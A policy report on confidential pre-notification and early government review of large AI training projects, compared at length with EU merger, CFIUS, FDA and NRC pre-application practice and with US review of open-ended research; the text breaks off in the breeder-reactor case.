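# Confidential pre-notification and early government review of large AI development projects

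## What early confidential review is, and how it differs from approval

Confidential pre-notification is contact between a company and a public authority before the company formally declares that a project is planned or ready. The company describes what it intends to do, officials ask questions and offer a first opinion, and the exchange binds neither side. Companies planning a merger in the European Union have long been able to talk to the European Commission this way before filing. The practice is new in AI. The White House's June 2026 Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, allows US developers to ask officials to look at models still under development but doesn't require them to.

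Under an approval regime, also called licensing, an activity is unlawful until an authority permits it. After a pre-notification talk, the company may go ahead whatever officials thought of the plan, unless another law prevents it, and officials may still object later. People tend to confuse the two because in both cases a company shows the state its plans before it acts.

What there is to show depends on how far along the model is.

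### From training data to public release

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning data, much of it from the internet. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process the data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this produces a "base model" with broad knowledge that still needs refining before use.

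Before pre-training starts, officials can review only a plan. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that a risk assessment at this point might include evidence about the capabilities and risks the developer expects, details of its information security, and its plans for testing. He concedes that developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even deploying it, which is the main weakness of reviewing so early. Tests on partly trained versions during the run would help, and Belfield expects regulators to want them.

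Post-training then turns the base model into something useful. Engineers train it further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They typically alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. So officials can now learn less about the finished model from a pre-training plan, even an honest one, than they could have a few years ago.

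Worrying test results also start to appear during post-training. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) argue that developers should tell governments about "precursory" capabilities, which are abilities that precede dangerous ones, as soon as internal tests detect them. They surveyed the rules and voluntary commitments of 2024 and found that information usually reached governments late, often only at deployment.

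A company can use a model internally long before the public hears of it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. By then the system is already performing tasks and producing value. Staff often use versions with fewer safeguards than customers get, and the system may be able to read the company's private code or launch new training runs. Outsiders can't see any of this, so officials have no customer complaints or independent research to draw on and depend on what the company reports. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts the useful information into four categories: the model's capabilities, how staff use it, the safety measures around it, and who in the company is responsible for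 decisions about it.

Developers often release a model in two steps, first to selected partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, and later to the public. Under Executive Order 14409, government access comes before the partner release and lasts up to 30 days. Officials can also keep testing after the public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements that gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government science agency, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI both before and after release. But testing after release is less useful when the developer publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download, because nobody can recall them.

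In practice the stages overlap. A company may be refining one version while its staff work with an earlier one and another team plans the next pre-training run.

### A hypothetical developer and its compute

Larkfield, a hypothetical company, plans to train a model on 20 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model will have 1 trillion active parameters, which are the parameters used to process each token.

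Lawmakers have often used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training, to decide which models deserve attention. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the reason: compute combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number, typically proportional to the product of the two. A common rule of thumb sets the constant at 6. For each token, each active parameter accounts for about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training procedure works out the correction. Hence:

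Compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens
= 6 × (1 × 10¹²) × (20 × 10¹²)
= 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is twelve times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and 20% above the 10²⁶ threshold that American rules have used. Larkfield knows before training starts that, if the chips run at a constant speed for 100 days, it will cross the lower threshold on about day 9 and the higher one on about day 84.

Larkfield's compute figure is approximate. The trade news site PPC Land reports that the EU guidelines let developers estimate compute from their hardware use or the model's design, within a 30% error margin. For Larkfield, that margin gives a range of 0.84 to 1.56 × 10²⁶, so the true total could fall on either side of the higher threshold.

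Later training is a bigger problem for a reviewer than measurement error. Suppose Larkfield's engineers use another 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on unplanned reinforcement learning, raising the total to 1.5 × 10²⁶. This changes little for Larkfield, which was already over both lines. But a rival that planned to train on only 15 trillion tokens would have started at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the higher line, and the same additional training would put it above that line. An official who had read only the rival's original plan would have had no reason to expect this. The AI Act counts cumulative compute, so developers subject to it cannot ignore the additional training.

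### Pre-notification, notification, testing access and approval

Larkfield could deal with a government in several ways, which differ in what triggers them, when they happen, what legal effect they have and who sees the information.

| | Trigger | Timing | Legal effect | Who sees the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-notification | The developer's own choice | Before any formal statement, ideally while plans can still change | None: no clock starts and no permission follows | A small group of officials, in confidence |
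| Notification | A condition in law, such as a compute line | By a deadline tied to that condition | Discharges a duty and may start a clock | The authority; sometimes the public gets a summary |
| Testing access | Usually an agreement | Once a working model exists, before or after release | Whatever the agreement provides; a bad result does not by itself bar release | Government testers and the developer |
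| Approval | The developer's application | Before the training run or the release | The developer may not proceed without permission | The authority and any outside assessors it uses |

The AI Act contains an example of notification. Under the article that Pistillo and Stix quote, a provider must inform the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the legal condition, or of learning that it will meet it. On a natural reading, Larkfield would have to notify soon after it settles on its plan. Any conversation it chose to have with the Commission before then would be pre-notification. Not everyone uses the terms this way. Belfield writes that companies "prenotify" governments of training runs, but he means a compulsory notice, which a merger lawyer would call a notification.

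He also describes how a duty to announce a training run could become a duty to submit a risk assessment, and eventually a requirement to get permission, as with rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. Regulators could also require approval before release. Some companies may be wary of early talks because they could lead to such requirements. The Congressional Research Service describes the US order as stopping short of licensing or preclearance, but voluntary practice can make a later mandate easier to write.

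Merger practice has fairly clear rules about who sees the information. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025), a guide for practising lawyers, the Commission publishes a summary of the deal, without its confidential parts, once the companies notify. Its legal duty to protect confidential information already applies during pre-notification. There is less agreement about AI. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), a proposal, would give facts about development and deployment only to government, but would share facts about risks and safeguards with other developers and independent experts as well. It acknowledges that the two kinds of fact overlap considerably, which makes the division hard to apply. For example, a test result showing that a model can break into networks is a fact about risk, but competitors could also use it to judge how good the model is.

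### The course of a consultation

Merger control offers a detailed model. *Best Practices on the conduct of EC merger control proceedings* (2004), a guide from the European Commission's competition department (DG Competition), sets out the steps, and the Commission still lists it on its website. Most of the steps carry over to a developer like Larkfield, but the last one fits badly.

At first contact, the company sends a short memorandum so that the department can assign a suitable team, preferably at least two weeks before the expected filing and earlier in complex cases. Larkfield's memorandum would give the size of the training run, the planned start and the intended uses. This gives Larkfield a known contact and gives officials time to find people who understand the subject. But the existence and date of a training run are commercial secrets, and Larkfield cannot take them back once it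 has disclosed them. Officials may also commit scarce experts to a project that the company then drops.

During **scoping**, the two sides agree on what the file should cover. In a merger, for example, the companies may ask the Commission to waive information it doesn't need. A narrow scope means Larkfield does less work and discloses fewer secrets. It also gives officials a file they can manage to read, but they have to choose the scope when they know least about the project. If they agree to leave out biology because Larkfield describes its model as a coding tool, they may regret it. Discussing the scope can also widen it, which is a risk for Larkfield. The Congressional Research Service warns companies joining the US scheme to expect more probing questions about model design, training data and the results of red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its faults).

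Submitting the draft file is the most delicate step. DG Competition advises companies to "fully and frankly disclose" information on every market that might be affected, including those the companies believe are not. It also wants internal documents, including board presentations, as early as possible. The equivalent at Larkfield would be raw test results, incident records and memos in which its own staff express doubts. A company that hands these over can correct problems before they become formal objections, and officials see evidence before anyone has a position to defend. The risk for Larkfield is that it gives a government the best available case against its own model. Officials face the subtler risk that the draft is accurate but selective. They also have to protect what they receive, and the Congressional Research Service notes that sensitive model details gathered in federal systems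 could attract attackers.

Pre-notification of a merger has no fixed timetable, and Chambers notes that the case team will often want to understand the deal thoroughly before the formal review period starts. This suits officials, who get time that the formal procedure would not give them. The company gets a chance to clear up misunderstandings but cannot hold the officials to a deadline. Two companies waiting to merge can usually do little except answer questions. Larkfield would be paying for idle chips while it waited, so it would more likely begin the training run and answer while the model trains. The officials would then be asking about a plan that was already out of date.

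In an early review, officials say informally whether the draft filing is adequate or what it lacks. DG Competition reserves the right to declare the formal filing incomplete even if officials called the draft adequate, and its informal guidance on jurisdiction creates no "legitimate expectations", the EU law term for assurances a person may rely on. Larkfield learns of likely objections while changes are still easy to make, but it may mistake a friendly meeting for clearance. Officials can steer a project without the work of a formal decision, but if the model later causes harm, they will have to explain why they saw it and did not object.

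**Filing or release.** In a merger, the companies now file, the legal review period begins, and nothing in the earlier talks limits the investigation. Those talks matter because a binding decision follows them. Under a voluntary AI scheme, there may be nothing to file, and the consultation ends when the developer releases the model. Larkfield can release its model sooner, but without a formal decision it can't be sure that the matter is closed. Officials' influence depends on the company's goodwill and any other powers they can use.

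Those other powers may be considerable. In June 2026 Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, although Congress had passed no federal AI law, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. American developers therefore need no licence under the consultation scheme, but the government can still coerce them. The public, and perhaps developers, also have little text to consult. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had still not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

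### Why disclose early, and what is there to review?

How useful such a consultation would be for AI depends on what reason a company has to disclose damaging facts before it has to, and on what officials can review when a project has no fixed end.

Suppose Larkfield's tests show, midway through post-training, that the model is unexpectedly good at breaking into computer networks. Telling officials could lead to a delay and perhaps an order to stop, while Larkfield would lose nothing by staying silent if nobody found out. DG Competition argues that candour spares companies surprise submissions from third parties and late requests for information. That argument works for mergers because the Commission will question customers and competitors after the filing, and so has a fair chance of discovering an omission. It is much weaker here because no customers or competitors can contradict what Larkfield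 says about its internal tests. The motive for candour would have to come from a legal penalty, a benefit that only candid companies receive, or employees willing to report what they know.

A review could also become outdated even if Larkfield is honest. Its pre-training run is a defined project in roughly the way a merger is, with a design, a token budget and an end date, but development after that is open-ended. Kwon and Casper point out that a company can keep fine-tuning an internal system and connecting it to other systems without the scheduled releases that give outsiders a natural time to examine it. Officials who examined Larkfield's model in April might therefore be wrong about it by June. A promise to consult would have to specify which changes require a new consultation. Kwon and Casper found that the European rules left developers to judge which changes were material, while the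 California and New York laws did not define which changes between periodic reports required a new disclosure.

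## Talks before filing in mergers, foreign investment, medicines and nuclear power

Regulators in several older fields talk to companies before a formal filing, usually in confidence, and have rules on careless or dishonest disclosure. The European Commission talks to merging companies, and a US government committee talks to foreign investors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) meets makers of drugs and medical devices, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) meets reactor designers. In all four fields, unlike under the American AI scheme of June 2026, the government can still stop the deal or refuse to approve the drug or reactor after the talks.

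### EU merger control

Companies whose merger exceeds certain turnover thresholds may not complete it until the Commission clears it. Going ahead early can cost them up to 10% of worldwide turnover, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026). Nearly all of them talk to officials before filing.

The companies start the talks by asking the Commission for a case team, using a standard form. DG Competition offers talks to any companies that want them, even when the deal looks harmless. It prefers them to bring business managers as well as lawyers, because managers can explain how the market works. The simplest deals can skip this stage.

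After the opening memorandum, the company submits one or more drafts of Form CO, the official notification form. Finished forms often run to more than 100 pages and, in complex cases, to more than 1,000, not counting annexes. They describe the deal, the reasons for it, the companies' activities and the markets where they compete. They also give contact details for customers and competitors whom officials may want to question. The internal documents the Commission wants can include the emails of key individuals. Companies that want credit for the merger's benefits should make the case for them in the draft, since officials need time to check it.

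DG Competition normally takes five working days to read a substantially complete draft merger filing, then comments on it in a meeting or by telephone. Officials also point out where the merger might harm competition, and they often ask several rounds of questions before signalling that the companies may file.

Nothing said in the talks is binding, and the legal review period starts only on the working day after the companies submit a complete notification. Officials then have 25 working days for a first review, called Phase I, or 35 if the companies offer remedies or a member state asks to take over the case. An in-depth Phase II investigation adds 90 working days, which extensions can raise to 125. Officials can also pause the count while they wait for information they have formally demanded.

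If the Commission declares the form incomplete, Phase I begins only when it receives a complete one. Incorrect or misleading information counts as incomplete. DG Competition may first give companies a day or two to fix an omission, but not if the omission immediately hinders the investigation. This power gives officials considerable influence during the supposedly non-binding talks before filing. They can't reject a merger at this stage, but they can decline to say that the draft is ready, and a company that files anyway risks losing weeks.

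DG Competition keeps pre-notification talks confidential. It contacts customers and competitors before notification only in exceptional cases, when the deal is already public and the companies have had a chance to comment. So while a deal is secret, officials have little information beyond the companies' account.

### Delay outside the legal deadline

Chambers estimates that the talks, which have no deadline, take perhaps a week or two in simple cases and can last many months in complex ones. *Real review timetables under the EU Merger Regulation* (Cook, 2017) approximates their length by counting the days from a deal's public announcement to its formal filing, because the date of first contact is confidential. The average rose from 53 days in 2000 to 112 in 2016 for deals decided in Phase I under the normal procedure, from 46 days in 2005 to 65 in 2016 for deals under the simplified procedure,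 and from 54 days in the early 1990s to 127 in 2011–2016 for deals that went to Phase II.

This rough measure overstates the length of the talks when companies announce a deal and are then slow to prepare the paperwork. It understates the length when companies approach the Commission before announcing anything, which Cook thinks is more common. He also left out gaps of five days or less and gaps of more than 300 days. None of these limitations obviously explains why the trend runs in the same direction for every type of case.

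Cook, a lawyer at a firm that advises merging companies, objects that businesses can now learn little from the legal deadlines about how long a review will take. By his count, the basic statutory periods cover only about a quarter to a third of the time between announcement and decision. He also says that average pre-notification in Phase I cases is more than three times as long as the 25-working-day review, but this compares calendar days with working days. Twenty-five working days are 35 calendar days, so the 2016 pre-notification average of 83 days for all Phase I cases was about 2.4 times as long, which still supports his objection.

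Cook attributes much of the increase in the length of pre-notification talks to the courts, which struck down three of the Commission's merger prohibitions in 2002 and later required it to justify clearances as thoroughly as prohibitions. Because the deadlines after filing are fixed, the extra work moved to the period before filing. Officials don't seem to have become slower at reading drafts, but some companies appear to choose long talks in the hope of avoiding Phase II. Talks also got longer in simplified cases, where the Commission writes no reasoned decision, so the heavier demands on evidence explain little of the increase there.

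More recent figures show the same pattern. The law firm Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* (2026) covers only the few mergers that drew serious scrutiny; nearly 90% of all concluded cases took one of the simplified routes. In 2025 the Commission cleared nine deals in Phase I with remedies, after an average of ten months in pre-notification. The two deals that went to Phase II averaged 8.4 months of pre-notification talks and 7.1 months of formal review. In the second quarter of 2026, two deals with remedies took only about 7.8 months from announcement to decision, but Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026) still advises companies in that position to plan for 11 or 12.

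A deal can meet every legal deadline and still take most of a year, with much of that time passing before the formal filing. McDermott's *Global M&A trends* reports that the broadcaster RTL announced an acquisition in June 2025, filed in February 2026 and received clearance in April. The same imbalance occurs in national reviews. In Belgium, simplified cases in 2024 averaged 45 working days of pre-notification and eight of formal review, according to A&O Shearman's *Belgian merger control reviews impact M&A timelines*.

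A short statutory window for reviewing AI models could have the same effect. If officials get 30 days with a finished model and find that too short, they will probably ask to start earlier, and the developer will find it awkward to refuse because it needs their goodwill.

### Fines for misleading the Commission

A company that intentionally or negligently gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover. The Commission has imposed four such fines under the merger regulation that took effect in 2004.

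The largest concerned Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp. Facebook told the Commission in 2014 that it would not be able to match Facebook and WhatsApp users' accounts reliably and automatically. Two years later WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. The Commission found that the matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In May 2017 it fined the company €110 million for two infringements, one in the notification form and one in a reply to a question. The European Commission's press release on the decision, *Mergers* (2017), explains that the clearance stood because officials had also assessed the deal on the assumption that matching was possible.

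Cook counted 191 days between the announcement of that deal and the filing. Long preliminary contact evidently doesn't guarantee an honest filing. Officials protected themselves better by asking what would happen if the company's claim were wrong, and reviewers of an AI model could ask the same about a developer's claim that it lacks some dangerous ability.

General Electric's case is closer to that situation because it involved a product still in development. In January 2017 GE notified the Commission of its plan to buy LM Wind Power, a maker of turbine blades, and stated that it was developing no offshore turbine more powerful than its existing 6-megawatt model. Windtech International reports that the Commission then learned from a third party that GE was offering customers a 12-megawatt turbine. GE withdrew the notification on 2 February and, according to Agence Europe's *A €52 million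 fine against General Electric for providing incorrect information*, filed a new one eleven days later. Willkie's *The European Commission Fines General Electric EUR 52 Million* (2019) notes that the error did not affect the clearance, since the Commission relied on the corrected form. The Commission still fined GE €52 million on 8 April 2019. In 2021 it fined the chemicals company Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million, also for failing to disclose work in development.

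The Commission then found no such infringement for more than five years. On 8 October 2026, it fined the Irish building materials company Kingspan €40 million over its attempt to buy a Slovenian rival, Trimo. Macfarlanes' *Kingspan Fine And KKR Statement Of Objections Reveal Commission's Firm Stance* (2026) reports that Kingspan had claimed that certain key documents did not exist and that it could not supply facts that only it could supply. Kingspan was still liable even though it had abandoned the deal in April 2022. Legal 500's *Getting The Process Right* (2026) reports that the fine was €10 million for each of four infringements and that Kingspan intends to appeal.

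The investment firm KKR faces similar charges over its purchase of NetCo, an Italian broadband network. The Commission cleared the deal in May 2024, relying on KKR's statements that the network's long-term contracts with other telecom operators would stay in force and that their terms could change only by mutual agreement. Operators later complained that their prices had gone up anyway. KKR stands by its statements, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Commission Sends Statement Of Objections To KKR Over Incorrect Information* (2026), and the case is still open. The Commission could fine KKR, and it could also revoke the clearance and review the merger again. It has revoked a clearance on such grounds only once, for the merger of Sanofi and Synthélabo in 1999.

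Two features of these cases limit what an AI regulator could borrow. First, the fines apply to the notification and to replies to the Commission's requests for information. Loyens & Loeff's list does not include drafts sent during the early talks as such, so companies are careful in a draft largely because they will have to repeat it in a filing for which they can be fined. A voluntary AI scheme without a filing would lack that incentive. Second, detection depended on outsiders or on the company's own later conduct: a third party exposed GE, customers complained about KKR, and WhatsApp announced the feature that Facebook had called unworkable. Users might similarly expose a false statement about a released AI model, but a false statement about a model used only internally would probably not come to light this way.

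### US screening of foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, examines foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. Its review process is more like a voluntary AI scheme than merger control is, because most investors can choose whether to file.

The buyer and the American business usually start a review by filing together. Some deals require a filing, chiefly those involving critical technologies or a substantial foreign-government interest. The Committee can also review a deal that nobody reported. ByteDance, for example, bought the app Musical.ly in 2017 without seeking clearance. The Committee began examining the purchase two years later, and in 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to divest. Companies that file and obtain clearance get a "safe harbour", meaning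 the Committee will normally not review the deal again. This protection gives companies a reason to volunteer information, which a mere promise of friendly treatment would not.

The Treasury Department's *Voluntary notice filing instructions part 800* encourages the parties to a deal to consult the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States or send it a draft notice at least five business days before they file. Drafts go through the same secure portal as formal notices. The formal notice carries a fee that rises with the value of the deal, up to $300,000.

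Officials comment on the draft notice and say what else it should contain. They don't issue advisory opinions on whether a deal raises national security concerns or falls within their jurisdiction. If the companies stipulate that the Committee has jurisdiction, it must comment on the draft within ten business days, according to the text of the rule on CustomsMobile, a site that reprints federal regulations. The Committee has the same amount of time to comment on a formal notice or accept it.

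The company makes a concession that spares the government a legal argument, and in return the government must respond to the company's draft by a deadline. Companies notifying mergers to the European Commission have no such deadline at the draft stage.

Comments on a draft notice are not binding. A review of up to 45 days begins on the business day after staff find the formal notice complete and circulate it. *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (Federal Register, 2019) explains the 2018 law in which Congress extended this review from 30 days. An investigation of up to 45 more days may follow, with 15 extra in extraordinary circumstances. The President then has 15 days to decide whether to stop the deal, which brings the maximum to 120 days. Parties who run out of time often withdraw the notice and file again, which restarts the review.

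The parties must certify their information when they file and again near the end of the case, when the certificate covers everything they have added since filing. The Committee cannot conclude the case without the final certificate. It can reopen a deal it has already cleared if someone gave it false or misleading material information or left material information out. It can do so at any time, which is a more serious threat than a fine to a company that has since merged the two businesses. In late 2024, the Treasury also raised the maximum penalty for a material misstatement or omission from $250,000 to $5 million per violation.

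A statute bars the Committee from publishing what companies file, with limited exceptions, and exempts the material from freedom of information requests. This protection covers pre-notice consultations as well as formal notices. The Committee won't confirm that a deal is before it. If companies disclose information themselves, officials may then refer to it publicly.

Unlike an ordinary promise of confidence, a scheme like this would give Larkfield a law against disclosure and some assurance that officials will not issue an unexpected order about a model a month after Larkfield shows it to them. The assurance would be harder for officials to give, because a model may keep changing after they have cleared it.

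### FDA meetings before trials and device applications

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first submit an investigational new drug application, or IND. It may begin the trial 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". Companies often ask for a pre-IND meeting before they apply. For medical devices, the equivalent is a Pre-Submission, the most common type of what the agency calls a Q-Submission.

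The company, known as the sponsor, requests the meeting and decides which questions to ask. It can also skip the meeting and file a formal application. Startups and university laboratories tend to need the meeting most because they have the least experience with what the agency expects.

Before meeting the agency, a drug's sponsor sends a package that describes the product, the laboratory and animal data so far and the planned trial, and lists specific questions. The package normally arrives at least 30 days before the meeting. A device maker sends a description of the device, its intended use and the proposed tests, along with its questions. The agency encourages narrow questions, such as "Is this animal study long enough to support a 12-week trial?", because a broad one like "Is our programme acceptable?" will not get a usable answer.

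The FDA aims to hold a pre-IND meeting within 60 days of the request and sends preliminary comments shortly beforehand. These sometimes settle enough that the sponsor cancels the meeting. Sponsors can also ask for written answers only. For device Pre-Submissions, the agency aims to give written feedback within 70 days or five days before the meeting, whichever comes sooner. The agency agreed to these performance goals with industry in return for user fees, and the current agreements run to September 2027. A sponsor gets no automatic permission if the agency misses a goal.

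Advice given before filing is generally not binding. FDA regulations treat an employee's statement as an informal communication that represents that person's best judgement at the time. The agency goes somewhat further in its guidance on Q-Submissions, saying it intends to stand by its feedback as long as the later application matches what the sponsor described and no important new issue comes up. The value of the advice therefore depends on the sponsor's candour. If a sponsor hides an awkward toxicity result, the advice may not apply to its actual product.

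Sponsors who need a firmer commitment can ask for a special protocol assessment, in which the FDA agrees in writing on the design and size of certain trials. The agency can depart from the agreement only if the sponsor consents or a substantial scientific issue essential to judging safety or effectiveness emerges after testing has begun. For some device software, the agency can also approve planned changes in advance. Both arrangements work because the parties can write down exactly what they agreed to.

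The FDA protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and it will not normally acknowledge that an investigational new drug application (IND) exists unless the sponsor has made it public. These protections can change. In 2025 the agency began publishing many of the letters in which it declines to approve a product, with confidential details removed. It had previously kept these letters private, and companies had written their applications on that understanding.

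### Do early meetings improve the result?

Some of the better evidence concerns the European Medicines Agency, which gives similar scientific advice. *Factors associated with success of market authorisation applications* (Regnstrom and colleagues, 2010) examined 188 applications to the agency with outcomes between 2004 and 2007, of which about 73% succeeded. Obtaining advice made no clear difference by itself. Companies that obtained advice and followed it did much better than the rest, while those that obtained it but did not follow it did worse. Larger companies also succeeded more often.

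Companies choose whether to ask for advice and whether to follow it, so this evidence does not prove that following the advice helps. A company with money, experienced staff and a promising drug can afford to run the longer trial that officials recommend. One that is short of cash may ignore the advice and would probably have struggled anyway. The bias can also run the other way, since companies with unusual or difficult products have more reason to ask for a meeting.

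Comparing approval rates can also mislead because the rates leave out projects that never reach an application. Suppose 100 sponsors hold early meetings and 100 similar sponsors don't, and 60 drugs in each group are good enough for approval. Without meetings, all 100 sponsors apply and 60% succeed. With meetings, 20 sponsors learn that their plans are hopeless and drop them. The other 80 apply and 60 succeed, a rate of 75%. No drug has improved, and no more patients have benefited from a new treatment. The meetings did save 20 sponsors a wasted application, but that benefit is smaller than the higher approval rate suggests.

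Comparisons of review times have the same weakness. EU mergers with long pre-notification are mostly the difficult ones, so a simple comparison would suggest that talking to officials lengthens reviews. A fairer test would compare sponsors who got a meeting with similar sponsors whom the agency turned away for lack of staff. Anyone who claims that early consultation will speed up AI releases should specify the comparison group.

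### Reactor designers and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Building or operating a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose reviews have often taken years. The NRC therefore encourages designers to talk to its staff well before they apply, particularly if the design differs from the large water-cooled reactors for which it wrote most of its rules.

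The reactor designer starts the talks by telling the NRC what it plans and proposing a programme of meetings and documents. The agency bills the designer by the hour for staff time, although Congress has told it to charge developers of advanced reactors a lower rate. The charge discourages idle enquiries, but it also means that a small company pays for officials to learn about its technology.

The company may begin by submitting informal white papers that set out its approach to a problem. A topical report is more formal and covers a single safety subject, such as a method for calculating how fuel behaves in an accident, in enough detail for the staff to judge it independently of any particular plant. Shortly before applying, the company can also ask for a readiness assessment, in which staff check the draft application for gaps, much as a merger case team reads a draft Form CO.

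Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff respond to a white paper with comments and to a topical report with a safety evaluation, which states whether they accept the method and under what limits and conditions. Reviewing a topical report commonly takes many months. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, told the NRC to adopt an 18-month limit for final decisions on applications to build and operate new reactors, counted from the first step that the law requires. Voluntary talks come before that step, so they don't count toward the limit. The merger experience suggests that more work will move into these talks if 18 months proves too short.

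Comments in meetings and on white papers don't bind the agency. But later applications can cite an approved topical report, and the staff will not normally repeat the review unless new information undermines the report or the application falls outside its conditions.

Topical reports may be the most useful of these devices for AI. Larkfield could ask officials to assess its method of testing for dangerous cyber capabilities, separately from any model, and then cite the result each time it trains a new version. Testing methods change more slowly than models, but they do change, and a test that officials approved for one model might miss something in a more capable successor. Officials would therefore need to set the conditions of an approval as carefully as they decide whether to grant it.

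The NRC keeps much less of its early talks secret than regulators in the other systems do. It puts most correspondence with applicants in a public electronic library and opens many of its meetings to the public. A company that wants to keep proprietary information confidential must request this and explain why in a sworn statement. Neighbours and critics of a project can therefore follow the early talks, which makes it harder for the NRC or the company to misremember them later.

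### Oklo's application

Early contact can go on for years without settling the main questions, as it did for Oklo, a California company that designs small reactors. Oklo began pre-application discussions with the NRC in 2016 about the Aurora, a reactor of about 1.5 megawatts, cooled without water, that it planned to build at Idaho National Laboratory. In 2018 the two sides tested a new, shorter application format. Oklo applied in March 2020, and the NRC accepted the application for review that June.

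Acceptance meant only that the staff had enough information to start the review. They soon focused on a few basic questions, including how Oklo had identified the worst accident it needed to plan for and how it had decided which components mattered for safety. Oklo sent further reports in 2021, but the staff found those insufficient too. On 6 January 2022 the NRC denied the application. It said Oklo had failed to supply information on several key topics, and significant gaps remained in its description of potential accidents and its classification of safety systems. The denial was "without prejudice", so Oklo could apply again.

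One can blame the company for not answering or the agency for accepting an application that lacked such basic material. Either way, the two sides had agreed on the format, but more than three years of discussion had not produced a shared view of what evidence would be sufficient. A binding stage eventually forced the disagreement into the open. In a purely voluntary consultation, the developer might have gone ahead without the officials ever having to say that their questions were still unanswered.

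Oklo returned to pre-application talks later in 2022. It went public in May 2024 after merging with an investment vehicle co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It also increased the planned reactor's capacity to 75 megawatts. In July 2025 the company announced that NRC staff had finished the first phase of a readiness assessment of its new draft application and found no significant gaps. This kind of check would have been most valuable before Oklo's first application.

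Oklo broke ground in Idaho in September 2025. By then the Department of Energy had selected the company for a pilot programme under which the department, rather than the NRC, can authorise certain reactors. By November Oklo was planning to use that route for its first Aurora reactor, and at the end of 2025 it still had no NRC licence to build one. A company has less reason to act on a regulator's early questions when it can seek approval from another part of government. This is also a risk for AI if several agencies offer competing reviews.

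### Commitments that recur

The same few promises and duties appear in all four systems, but most become enforceable only after the company files. The main exception is confidentiality, which protects the company starting with the first contact. Companies are also freest to withdraw at the start, and some systems limit withdrawal once there is a formal application.

| | EU mergers | CFIUS | FDA | NRC |
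|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The clock starts only when the form is complete | Staff check the notice before the review begins | Advice holds only for the product and plans that the sponsor described | Information must be complete and accurate in all material respects |
| Correction | Officials may allow a day or two to repair an omission | A final certificate covers everything added since filing | Once trials begin, sponsors report serious unexpected reactions within 15 days, or 7 if fatal or life-threatening | Applicants report information with significant safety implications within two working days |
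| Penalties | Fines of up to 1% of turnover; possible revocation of clearance | Up to $5 million per violation; the Committee can reopen a cleared deal | The agency can withdraw an approval that rests on an untrue statement; prosecution is possible | Civil fines, and possible loss of the licence for a material false statement |
| Confidentiality | Officials hold the talks in strict confidence | A statute bars disclosure, and officials won't confirm that a filing exists | The agency protects trade secrets and normally does not acknowledge an IND | Most papers are public, and companies must request protection for the rest |
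| Freedom to withdraw | Companies can abandon a deal, but liability for earlier false statements continues | Free before filing; afterwards the Committee must agree | Sponsors can drop a project or withdraw an application | Free before applying; afterwards the agency can attach conditions |

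## How governments have reviewed research with no fixed end point, 1973 to 2025

The rules on mergers, foreign investment, medicines and reactors are all written for a defined project. Each filing describes one deal or product, so officials can tell when the filing is complete, and their clearance covers only what it describes.

Research fits this pattern badly. A laboratory can state its budget and methods in advance but not its results, which may change what it does next. Officials can't really call its file complete, and their permission may soon refer to work the laboratory has stopped doing. A fixed design gives both sides a definite proposal to discuss, although it doesn't guarantee a successful review, as Oklo found.

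American courts and agencies have had to review work with no fixed end point, including a reactor research programme, experiments on dangerous pathogens, and medical software that changes after doctors start using it.

### The breeder reactor case

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires US federal agencies to write a detailed environmental impact statement before major actions that significantly affect the environment. Once the agency has considered the effects and published its findings, it needs no one's permission to proceed.

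In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission was developing the liquid metal fast breeder reactor, which turns ordinary uranium into new nuclear fuel as it runs. The programme received $130 million in fiscal 1972, and the government expected to spend a total of more than $2 billion on it. The Commission agreed to write an environmental impact statement for each test facility and demonstration plant, but refused to write one yet for the whole programme, which it considered too speculative to analyse. The Scientists' Institute for Public Information sued.

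Judge J. Skelly Wright (1973), in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission*, ruled for the group on behalf of the federal appeals court in Washington. He saw that a statement written too early would contain only guesses, while one written too late would be accurate and useless, because the agency would already have spent the money and given up the alternatives. To find the right moment, he asked four questions:

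- How likely is the technology to become commercially viable, and how soon?
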